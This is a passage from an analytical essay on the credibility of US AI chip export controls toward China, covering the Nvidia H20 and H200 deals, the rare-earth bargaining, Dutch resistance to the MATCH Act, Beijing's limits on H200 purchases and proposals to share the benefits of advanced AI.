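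There is also statistical evidence. Crescenzi (2007) found that countries with violent pasts were more likely to become involved in later military disputes. Sechser (2016) found that countries resisted demands more often when the government making them had attacked or threatened them before. These are correlations, and an aggressive country may provoke resistance for reasons other than its record, such as being a dangerous neighbor. The experiment on the Diaoyu Islands avoids this problem by assigning China's record at random, but the crisis it describes is imaginary.

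The skeptics can point to Libya, whose leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his nuclear program in 2003 after American and British officials assured him that they would not attack him if he did. In 2011 the United States and its allies helped rebels overthrow him. Iran still signed a nuclear deal with Washington four years later, which suggests that a broken promise does not ruin a country's credibility. Past conduct seems to matter, but heavy sanctions and a carefully designed assurance can outweigh it.

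### Leaders and countries

A broken promise may damage the reputation of the leader who broke it, of the country, or of both. In Cebul and colleagues' summary, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018) conclude that reputations attach more to leaders who have unusual influence over the policy in question. They also find that reputations can outlast an administration. Cebul and colleagues mention Trump's reputation for volatility, which could belong to the leader, and the US reputation for refusing to negotiate with groups that take Americans hostage, which belongs to the country.

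By this reasoning, much of the distrust created by the chip deals should attach to Trump, because he bargained over them personally and the law lets a president change them quickly. It might then fade under a successor, though the Iran talks give reason to doubt that it would fade completely. Biden had been vice president when the United States signed the 2015 deal, and he wanted to restore it, but Iran still asked for a guarantee because its negotiators were worried about the presidents who would come after him.

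## What the deals did to US threats

Critics of the chip deals expected the damage to outlast Trump, because they thought it would attach to US export controls in general. Their argument has four steps:

1. The government restricts a chip and gives national security as the reason.
2. It lifts the restriction in return for something that doesn't make the chip any safer, such as money.
3. Others conclude that the security reason was weak, or that officials will trade security away.
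4. They treat the next restriction as an opening bid, so they bargain or wait when they might have complied.

After the 15 percent deal, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said that "by putting a price on our security concerns", the government was signaling that its principles were "negotiable for the right fee" (Gordon, 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). Two weeks earlier, before anyone had mentioned a fee, he and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had written a letter objecting to the use of the H20 in trade talks. They called this "a dangerous signal that critical guardrails are up for negotiation" (summarized in House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025, *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration*).

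The London think tank Chatham House did not expect the chips to change much for China and was more worried about the precedent. Its *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) calls the choice "a clear case of either all-in or all-out", because a 15 percent levy does nothing to reduce the risk.

After the H200 announcement, Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) wrote in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that China learns the United States will back down "under pressure or for expedience", and that this "reduces the leverage of future controls." Michael Horowitz, also of CFR, thought China might respond to the offer by demanding Blackwell chips.

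The last step matters even for a control meant only to keep chips out of China. If Beijing thinks Washington will lift the control in exchange for concessions, it has a reason to apply pressure until Washington does, which makes the control harder to keep.

### How much should one reversal matter?

The third step depends on why the government lifted the restriction. Suppose an official in Beijing is 80 percent sure that US restrictions reflect firm security judgments, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they are bargaining positions. The official expects Washington to lift a firm restriction within a few months only 10 percent of the time, but a bargaining position 60 percent of the time. If Washington then lifts one, the official's confidence that it was firm should be:

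(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 40 percent

One reversal has cut the official's confidence in half. But now suppose that China's own chips had improved so much that even a government with firm views would have lifted the restriction 40 percent of the time. The calculation becomes:

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 73 percent

The numbers are invented, but they show why the official explanation matters. A reversal with a believable reason does little harm to the credibility of US threats. The harm also depends on how widely others generalize, since an official who concludes that the H20 was always for sale might not conclude the same about Blackwell chips or the machines that make them.

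### The defenders' case

The administration first replied that the chips posed little risk. On August 13, 2025, a television interviewer asked Bessent about the charge that the government was putting a price on security. Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent* (2025) quotes his answer that the H20 was "four, five, six levels down the chip stack". In June he had told the Senate that the H20 was "a very upper-end chip" and cited the restriction on it as proof that the administration was tough on China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025).

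Others made the case more consistently. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, points out that the H200 belongs to a 2022 generation of chips, so China would get good American chips but not the best. White House spokesperson Kush Desai told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that the critics had been silent when the Biden administration let Nvidia sell the H20 freely. This is a reasonable defense of the July decision, which largely restored what Chinese companies could do until April, so the April restriction could be seen as the exception. It does not work for the H200, because Chinese companies could not legally import that chip before the deal without overcoming a presumption of denial.

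The risk also depended on the quantity. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at a Washington advisory firm, told Reuters that a million H20s could significantly narrow the American lead in AI or even end it (Malay Mail, 2025). Nvidia sold far fewer than that under the August licenses, so the sales barely tested either side's view of the risk.

The second reply was that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick wanted to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Bessent feared a "digital Belt and Road", in which Chinese chips would become the standard in other countries, much as China's Belt and Road program has built ports and railways there. According to Combs, in *Nvidia to 'follow the rules'*, Nvidia argued that the H20 won developers over to American technology and that the government had "full visibility and authority"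 over every sale.

If the sales kept China dependent on Nvidia, later US threats would be stronger, because a country that runs its AI industry on Nvidia's chips has more to lose from a cutoff than one that has already replaced them. Washington would be giving up some pressure now to have more later. The Diplomat's *China and the US-Nvidia Deal* calls this strategy "engage to constrain" and doubts it, because Chinese firms could use the reprieve to prepare for the next restriction. Rhodium Group likewise thinks the plan conflicts with China's determination to end its dependence on the US. Lutnick's remark about wanting Chinese customers addicted probably gave them another reason to look for other suppliers.

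The third reply was that controls are useful to trade. "They had things we wanted. We have things they wanted," Bessent said of the talks with China in July. Dominic Chiu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, similarly told The Edge Singapore that Trump had no ideological attachment to controls and would use them to gain concessions. The implied argument is that a control can win concessions only if it can be lifted. This is sound up to a point, since a threat needs a matching assurance that it will be withdrawn if the other side complies.

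But the second and third replies undermine each other. If the United States benefits from selling chips to China, then withholding them hurts the United States too, and China has little reason to make concessions to end the restriction. Bessent made both arguments in one interview. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025), he said that refusing to sell the H20 would only hurt Nvidia and push customers towards other suppliers, and also that the restriction had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

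### Chips for magnets

The trade Bessent was describing began with rare earths. China provides about 90 percent of the world's supply, and manufacturers need them for the magnets in cars and weapons. In spring 2025 China halted exports in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, then made exporters apply for licenses, which stopped production at some factories in the United States and Europe.

The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to postpone their largest tariff increases, but China's rare earths were slow to arrive. Later that month Washington restricted exports of jet engine technology, chip design software and some chemicals, reportedly in response (Fortune, 2025). Talks in London in June produced a framework. According to a Chinese statement quoted by Fortune (2025), China would "review and approve eligible export applications" and the United States would lift "a series of restrictive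 measures".

Both governments acknowledged that exchange. They did not agree about whether the H20 was part of it:

| Date in 2025 | Who | Account of the link between chips and rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | A senior US official | Washington is willing to lift controls on certain chips in return for rare earths |
| June 11 | Bessent, to the Senate | There is no such exchange |
| July 15 | Bessent | The H20 restriction was a negotiating chip |
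| July 15 | Sacks | The H20 was part of the overall trade negotiation |
| July 15 | Lutnick | "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" |
| July 18 | China's Commerce Ministry | Washington approved the H20 on its own initiative |
| July 23 | Lutnick | Washington offered to lift the H20 controls in return for magnets |

Lutnick was the most definite, saying in a television interview that Washington had told China, as part of the magnet agreement, that H20 sales would resume, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). A week later he made the permission sound more conditional, saying Trump had decided that the Chinese could buy the H20 "if things are going well with China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025).

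*U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), in which the newsletter Pekingnology translated the ministry's polite reply, shows that the ministry treated the H20 approval as separate from the restrictions discussed in London. The ministry said that Washington had lifted those restrictions in early July, had "now taken the initiative" to allow the H20 as well, and should go on to remove other restrictions.

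Each side had a motive for its version. American officials could present a reversal as a hard bargain rather than a favor to Nvidia. By accepting that account, Beijing would have admitted that it had wanted the chip and had made concessions to get it. Huang's meeting with Trump on July 10 may instead explain the timing, since Nvidia announced four days later that it expected licenses. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks cited a New York Times report that Trump changed his mind at that meeting without consulting the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy. They also wrote that the talk of a negotiating chip contradicted sworn testimony by Jeffrey Kessler of BIS.

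Three senior American officials linked the H20 to the rare-earth talks, so Washington probably did connect the two. It is much less clear that China gave anything extra for the chip, because the restrictions Washington imposed in May on software and engine technology would be enough to explain China's concession. Washington's gain was also limited, because China promised to approve license applications but kept the license requirement. By October 2025 China had expanded its rare-earth controls, and its Commerce Ministry was defending them while promising to approve most applications, according to Trivium China's *MofCom claps back at Bessent and Greer* (2025).

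### Giving way and selling

Washington's critics often treat the July approval and the August payment as a single offense, but the two should harm credibility in different ways.

A government under pressure may allow the sale of a chip it still believes is dangerous, because its car factories are about to close. The other side learns that the pressure works, and China can apply it again for as long as it dominates rare earths. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded."

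Selling for revenue casts more doubt on the security case, because nothing forced the government to sell. But Nvidia and AMD were supposed to pay the 15 percent, not China, so Beijing learned little about what it could offer next time. The lesson was mainly for companies. Before August 2025, they had assumed that no payment would get them around a control, according to *Unusual Nvidia deal on China exports raises new security risks*, a Reuters story in InnovationAus. The story quotes a fund manager who thought firms selling other strategic products to China might regard such payments as a burden or as "a lifeline".

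So giving way probably does more to weaken US threats against China, while selling does more to damage US credibility with allies, who accepted the controls because Washington told them security required it.

Some later events suggest that China learned that pressure works. CSIS's *London Calling* interpreted China's handling of rare earths as a sign of growing confidence in its ability to exploit such chokepoints. After China expanded its controls in October 2025, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. But Washington had issued that rule only in September, so China may have been retaliating for it rather than repeating a tactic that had worked in July. China also suspended some of its own controls in November, so it seems more likely that each government can hurt the other than that Washington always gives in.

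The ministry's request in July for further concessions is weaker evidence than it may seem that Beijing had come to regard every control as negotiable. If Padilla is right, Beijing had been asking for the same thing for decades.

### The allies

US export controls on China depend on other countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, Japanese firms make other essential equipment, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Washington spent years persuading these governments to limit their companies' sales to China, which cost the companies revenue and angered Beijing. Chatham House warned that Washington might struggle to make such demands again after undermining its own security argument. Padilla thought allies would wonder why they should restrict their exports when the United States was "prepared to trade them away".

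Analysts disagreed about whether the allies would keep following American policy. *Nvidia and AMD's 'special treatment' from Trump* (Gordon, 2025) quotes Mario Morales of the research firm IDC, who expected some countries and companies to "break away" from it. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, expected the coalition to hold because its members would not want to risk the uncertain results of disrupting it.

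The Netherlands provides the best evidence so far. In 2023 it limited exports of some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and ASML has never shipped its more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. The MATCH Act, which congressional leaders agreed to attach to the 2026 defense bill, would cover more DUV machines and stop ASML from servicing those already in China. If allies missed the bill's 150-day deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

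The Dutch government has resisted the bill increasingly strongly. In June 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to warn against "cooperation by force", according to Sterling and Alper's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. In November he told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). If the bill passes, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the European Union and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report cited in Ma's Chinese state newspaper article, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026). In early December the Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

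The critics predicted this, but the chip deals do not seem to have caused it. Dutch officials object that the bill would override their right to set their own export rules. The Netherlands also has a large commercial interest. China provided about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, or more than €10 billion, and the company's finance chief estimated that a full ban on servicing would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. A Dutch minister would have opposed the bill for these reasons even without Nvidia's sales to China.

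Allied resistance also predates the deals. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the chip industry, told Gordon that Dutch and Japanese officials had resisted serious alignment with American controls when Biden was president. In June 2025, a month before the H20 reversal, Kessler complained to Congress that allies were undermining the controls and threatened to act without them, according to *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025).

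In the argument over ASML, critics find it inconsistent to restrict older Dutch machines while Nvidia sells advanced chips to China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The complaint was already becoming outdated, since Nvidia had announced the end of those sales the day before. Still, the deals gave opponents of American controls a useful argument, even if they did not create the opposition.

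The Dutch have kept their existing controls but refused to tighten them further on American terms. On the June trip when he lobbied against the bill, Sjoerdsma also signed a declaration joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains.

For Japan and South Korea, the claim that the deals would weaken allied controls still rests on predictions made in August 2025. Both have joined Pax Silica, but membership is weak evidence of how strictly they enforce their controls. Japan's behavior would be hard to interpret anyway, because its relations with China have been poor since November 2025, when its prime minister suggested that Japan might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In September 2026 China began requiring deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of a Japanese chipmaking chemical, according to Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new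 measures against its exports*. If Japan keeps its controls tight, that may be due more to its dispute with China than to confidence in Washington.

### What would a collapse have looked like?

If the deals had destroyed the credibility of American controls, several effects should have appeared by now. The table compares these expected effects with events up to early December 2026.

| Expected after a collapse | What happened |
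|---|---|
| Washington sells its best chips once China or Nvidia offers enough | It allowed the H200 after the H20, but no Blackwell chips |
| Washington avoids new controls that might provoke China | It issued the remote-access rule days before a planned summit between Trump and Xi |
| China ignores new controls as a bluff | China threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule |
| Allies drop their existing controls | The Netherlands kept its limits and fought additional ones |

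The first row partly supports the critics. In December 2025, four months after agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, Trump agreed to let it sell the much stronger H200. Anyone who predicted in August that the US would negotiate away its limit on the H200 would have been right, but the same prediction about Blackwell chips has not yet come true.

The remote-access rule is harder for the critics to explain. In August 2025 Triolo saw "no sign" that the Commerce Department was preparing to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in data centers abroad, and called this use a gaping loophole. Fifteen months later the department restricted it. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the announcement came close to the summit, when a government that wanted only to trade its controls away would have had the most reason to wait.

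China's response shows that it took the rule seriously. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but hoped it would return to "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing would have little reason to threaten retaliation if it thought the rule was a bluff, and little to gain from a conditional threat if it was certain that Washington would never change the rule. The response makes most sense if Beijing believes that the rule will hurt and that Washington might still be talked out of it.

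That belief would be reasonable, because Washington lifted the H20 restriction after about three months. By early December 2026, the remote-access rule had been in force for just over two weeks. It will match the H20 restriction's duration only in late February 2027, shortly after the deadline for existing data centers to get their licenses.

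## How China responded to the offer of chips

The US government twice offered China chips that it had been withholding, and both times the Chinese government kept its own companies from buying most of them. It may have done so because it no longer trusted US export approvals, in which case the policy reversals of 2025 had already done the United States some harm. Or it may have been protecting Chinese chipmakers, and might have done the same even if US policy had been steady.

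### Questions about the H20

Nvidia announced the H20's return on July 14, 2025. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor", meaning a hidden way for outsiders to access it. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking, and said American experts believed Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches.

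Members of Congress had in fact introduced the lawmakers' proposal, the Chip Security Act, that May. But the security questions were also convenient. Chinese companies had bought $4.6 billion of H20s in the weeks before the April ban, and the regulator summoned Nvidia only after Washington had offered the chip again.

In August 2025, Chinese officials advised companies not to buy the H20, especially for work involving the government or national security, according to Bloomberg. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had offended senior officials and helped turn them against the chip. In September, the newspaper reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. Officials had reportedly concluded that Chinese processors were by then about as good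 as the Nvidia chips Washington allowed into China.

The advice worked. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and the large orders it had hoped for never came, according to a summary of its earnings call by the software company VectorShift. Those sales were less than a thousandth of the quarter's revenue, which was $57 billion according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia attributed the missing orders to geopolitics and growing competition in China.

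### The H200 orders

The H200 was harder to turn down because Chinese companies could use it to train large models, but Beijing did not let the orders through either. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), had to approve every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In May 2026, the roughly 10 Chinese firms that Washington had cleared to buy H200s had still not received any, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

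Representative Brian Mast published the US licensing figures in November 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast wants to restrict these sales, but the figures come from BIS records. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

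Beijing began to relent in July. The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could buy some H200s (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Each company had to tell the government how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000.

The Straits Times published this on July 9. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China so far. "Very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial," he added (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

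By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the Chinese mainland. Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland and told them they could ship those chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

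Hong Kong is a poor place to run them, because it doesn't have enough electricity to spare, as Tom's Hardware points out. An H200 draws up to 700 watts. The roughly 600,000 in storage there by early November would need:

600,000 × 700 watts = 420 megawatts

That is about the output of a medium-sized power station, not counting the power needed for cooling and the rest of the servers. Most of these chips were allowed to be shipped to Hong Kong, but in practice they could only be stored.

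### How "minimal" deliveries became $2.4 billion

Kessler's statement is compatible with Nvidia's later sales of $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China. He spoke less than a week after the first reports that Beijing would allow purchases, and 12 days before Nvidia's quarter ended. The sales came in the following quarter.

The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received cannot account for all of this revenue, since they would have had to cost $120,000 each. If an H200 sells for between $25,000 and $35,000, which is an assumption, the number sold was between:

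$2.4 billion ÷ $35,000 ≈ 69,000

$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 = 96,000

So Nvidia probably sold at least another 49,000 chips. Some may have gone to other mainland companies, since the Financial Times expected a few more companies to receive similar shipments soon. Customers may also have taken delivery in Hong Kong, which Nvidia counts as part of China in its revenue reports.

| | Number of chips |
|---|---|
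| Nvidia and AMD asked Washington to allow | 3.4 million |
| Washington approved by May 2026 | more than 879,000 |
| Beijing was considering in July 2026 | possibly under 200,000 |
| Nvidia sold from late July to late October 2026 (estimate) | 69,000 to 96,000 |
| ByteDance and Tencent received on the mainland by mid-August 2026 | about 20,000 |

The top two rows include AMD's chips and the others cover only the H200, so the comparison is rough. Even so, Beijing was considering less than a quarter of what Washington had already approved.

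### Four possible reasons

Beijing has not published a full explanation of its policy. Outsiders have offered four, and each would lead one to expect different behavior.

| If Beijing's main motive was... | Timing | Quantity | Location | Public statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of US supply | Buy early, before Washington changes its mind | As many as possible | On the mainland, out of Washington's reach | Complaints that Washington is unreliable |
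| Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Buy when Chinese chips fall short | Enough to cover the shortfall | Away from the market that Chinese chips serve | Calls for self-reliance |
| Fear of hidden controls | Buy after inspecting the chips | None for sensitive users, plenty for others | Away from sensitive networks | Security warnings |
| Bargaining | Buy around trade talks, in return for something | A few, with more held back | Wherever Beijing can release them quickly | Demands linked to the purchases |

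Distrust of Washington does not by itself explain why China let in so few H200s, although it is the explanation that matters most for American credibility. Chips keep working for years after delivery, whatever Washington does next, so a government that expected another ban would have hurried as many as possible onto the mainland. Beijing instead waited seven months after Trump's offer, then let in a small number and told companies to keep most of the others outside.

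A subtler kind of distrust fits China's response better. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have to rewrite much of it if the supply ends, so a government that expects a cutoff may want few of them to start using the chips. China had good reason to expect one after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, a move Caixin describes as an important bargaining chip in the tariff contest. But a government protecting its chipmakers would act in much the same way, so it is hard to tell the two motives apart from the outside.

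The timing, quantity and location of the purchases are consistent with an effort to protect Chinese chipmakers. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while it stayed focused on self-sufficiency. The companies had to justify each order. The chips were kept outside the mainland, reportedly to support Chinese chipmakers. The economic planner was in charge of approvals, not the internet regulator that had questioned Nvidia about security. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argues that the deliveries came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

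This explanation also has a problem, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and if it can already sell all of them, keeping the H200 out does not increase its sales this year. The benefit would have to come later. Developers who adapt to Huawei's chips during a shortage may stay with them once Huawei can make more, and investors may put more money into Chinese factories if they expect the government to keep Nvidia's share small.

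Beijing probably does fear hidden controls in chips in the government's own computers. That fear best explains its public statements in 2025, and cybersecurity was still among the concerns The Straits Times reported in July 2026. It explains the purchases less well, because the first companies to get the H200, ByteDance and Tencent, run services that hundreds of millions of Chinese people use. Moving a chip to Hong Kong would not prevent a remote shutdown either. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and Nvidia has to build location tracking into its exports, Beijing's reaction will show much more clearly how worried it is.

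The reports of the July 2026 easing attribute it to demand for computing power and do not mention an American concession, though Beijing had something to bargain with. Huang estimated in November 2025 that the Chinese market for data center chips was worth about $50 billion a year, and the stockpile in Hong Kong was large and easy to release. In July 2025 the Commerce Ministry had used the H20's return to ask Washington to remove other restrictions.

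In June 2026 the Commerce Department held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, according to a Reuters report cited by AsiaOne. By early July, DeepSeek was among the companies Beijing had told to expect H200s. The department reportedly wanted to avoid raising tensions with China in general, which is well short of a deal linking the two decisions, though the timing is suggestive.

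Protectionism therefore explains China's response best, and distrust of Washington is one reason for that protectionism. China's treatment of the two chips supports this explanation. Washington had changed its policy more times by mid-2026 than by the summer of 2025, so if Beijing had been acting mainly on distrust, it should have been at least as strict about the H200 as about the H20. It was more lenient, presumably because Chinese companies needed the H200 for training and had closer substitutes for the H20.

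China's restraint in buying Nvidia's chips is fairly weak evidence that the chip deals damaged American credibility. Beijing has wanted its own chip industry since well before 2022, and it would probably have limited Nvidia's sales even if Washington had never banned the H20. The ban and its reversal made it easier to argue for self-sufficiency inside China, though nobody can say by how much.

### The companies wanted the chips

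Chinese companies were more interested in the offer than Beijing was. Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips, which they would hardly have done without interested buyers. The figure probably overstates demand, because companies that expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, and exporters may have applied for sales that were far from certain. But even a quarter of that figure would be 850,000 chips, several times what Beijing was willing to allow.

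A broad range of companies is also interested. By May, Washington had cleared Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. In July it approved two other firms and a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE.

Chinese companies also looked abroad for computing power. On May 31, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued guidance on a possible loophole that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies obtain Blackwell chips. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, asked Kessler why the guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep any such chips they already had. Kessler answered that companies without a license should report themselves. Other Chinese companies rented computing power from foreign data centers, which was legal until the remote-access rule.

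Chinese companies and the government faced different risks. A company short of computing power may fall behind its competitors within months, and it suffers only a small part of the harm if the whole country comes to depend on American chips. The government has to consider that harm, and it can accept slower progress at ByteDance to strengthen Huawei.

Chinese companies did not need much trust in Washington to want Nvidia's chips, because a company that buys an H200 can keep using it after the next ban. Renting computing power is riskier, because the company needs access for as long as it trains and runs its models. By steering Nvidia's chips away from the mainland, Beijing gave companies another reason to do their computing abroad, where they were more exposed to a change in American policy. This suggests that the reliability of American supply was not Beijing's main worry.

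### China's own two-month promises

China also makes short, reversible commitments. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of several measures against the United States by two months, just as Washington did with the Affiliates Rule. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that the two governments had agreed in September to extend their broader trade arrangement until January 10, 2027, which probably explains why BIS chose two months.

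| Government | What it suspended or extended | Until |
|---|---|---|
| China | A 24 percent additional tariff on American goods | January 10, 2027 |
| China | Special port fees on ships linked to the United States | January 10, 2027 |
| China | Export controls on 16 American organizations, and trade limits on 11 others | January 10, 2027 |
| China | A ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | January 27, 2027 |
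| United States | The Affiliates Rule | January 10, 2027 |
| United States | Measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries | January 9, 2027 |
| United States | Exemptions from some tariffs on Chinese goods (178 of them) | January 10, 2027 |

Some of China's suspensions closely resemble American licensing. In April 2025 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organizations. While the ban is suspended, Chinese exporters must still apply for a license, which the Commerce Ministry grants if the application meets its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). An American buyer of Chinese materials, like a Chinese buyer of the H200, therefore depends on a foreign official's approval under a policy that may soon change.

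China also made its promises conditional on what the United States did next. Its tariff commission noted that American officials planned to replace some of their tariffs with new ones under a different law, and said China would adjust its own tariffs as appropriate.

On November 17, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule but did not specify them. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

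China's suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and other electronics, was due to end on November 27. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse, but on November 24 the Commerce Ministry extended it to January 27, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ministry may still retaliate, but the extension suggests that Beijing wanted to keep the dispute over data centers from ending the wider truce.

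### What can they still agree on?

Both governments now seem to treat many of their commitments as short and renewable, which is different from breaking them. The main suspensions agreed in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025 lasted their full year, and both sides then renewed them. Song Guoyou of Fudan University in Shanghai told Ma that the renewals helped build confidence in existing agreements. Ma writes for a Chinese state newspaper, and the experts it quotes rarely criticize Beijing, but the dates support Song on this point.

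A short-term promise can be easier to believe because neither government has to trust the other for long, and each can stop cooperating within weeks if the other cheats. This works for exchanges that both sides can complete before the term ends, such as a shipment of magnets, a tariff cut or a batch of chips that the buyer pays for on delivery.

It works badly for anything that takes longer to pay off. Suppose a company needs 18 months of access to make a data center worthwhile. That is nine terms of two months, so after the first one the two governments must renew eight times. If each renewal has a 95 percent chance, and the chances are independent, the probability that access lasts is:

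0.95⁸ ≈ 66 percent

If each renewal has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all of them happen falls to 43 percent. These chances are probably not independent, since two governments that have renewed four times may find the fifth renewal easier. But a careful investor would still want a higher return, a domestic supplier or a longer commitment.

Market analysts told Ma that the two-month extensions in November could steady fourth-quarter export orders but were only a temporary reprieve. Exporters can fill those orders before January 10, but a mine, a chip factory or a data center takes longer to build, so a company planning one has to guess what both governments will do many renewals from now.

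## What the deals imply for promises to share the benefits of AI

Some Americans who want the United States to build the most powerful AI first also want it to share the gains afterwards. A promise to share them would have to last much longer than a chip license.

### Who has promised what

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed such a promise in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 series of essays about superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, so the United States must build it first. He says the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win." The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share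 the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner proposes a separate offer to a broader group of countries, including non-democracies. They would also share in the peaceful benefits, and the United States would commit not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up building superintelligence themselves, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on uses with military value. He models the offer on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the program through which the United States began offering other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

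*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests a similar plan. A coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and then offer the benefits to "a wider and wider group of countries" in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits".

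Aschenbrenner would promise China noninterference, but Amodei hopes democracies will use their better AI to "win the information war" and give people under repressive governments tools that their rulers cannot censor. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) applies this idea to China. Beijing would get the benefits only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea, and AI would then help Chinese citizens get around censorship. China's leaders might refuse this offer even if they were certain Washington would keep its word, because they would expect the benefits to weaken their hold on power.

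Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei can bind the US government. Amodei's company could offer its models abroad, but the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter showed that the government can stop it.

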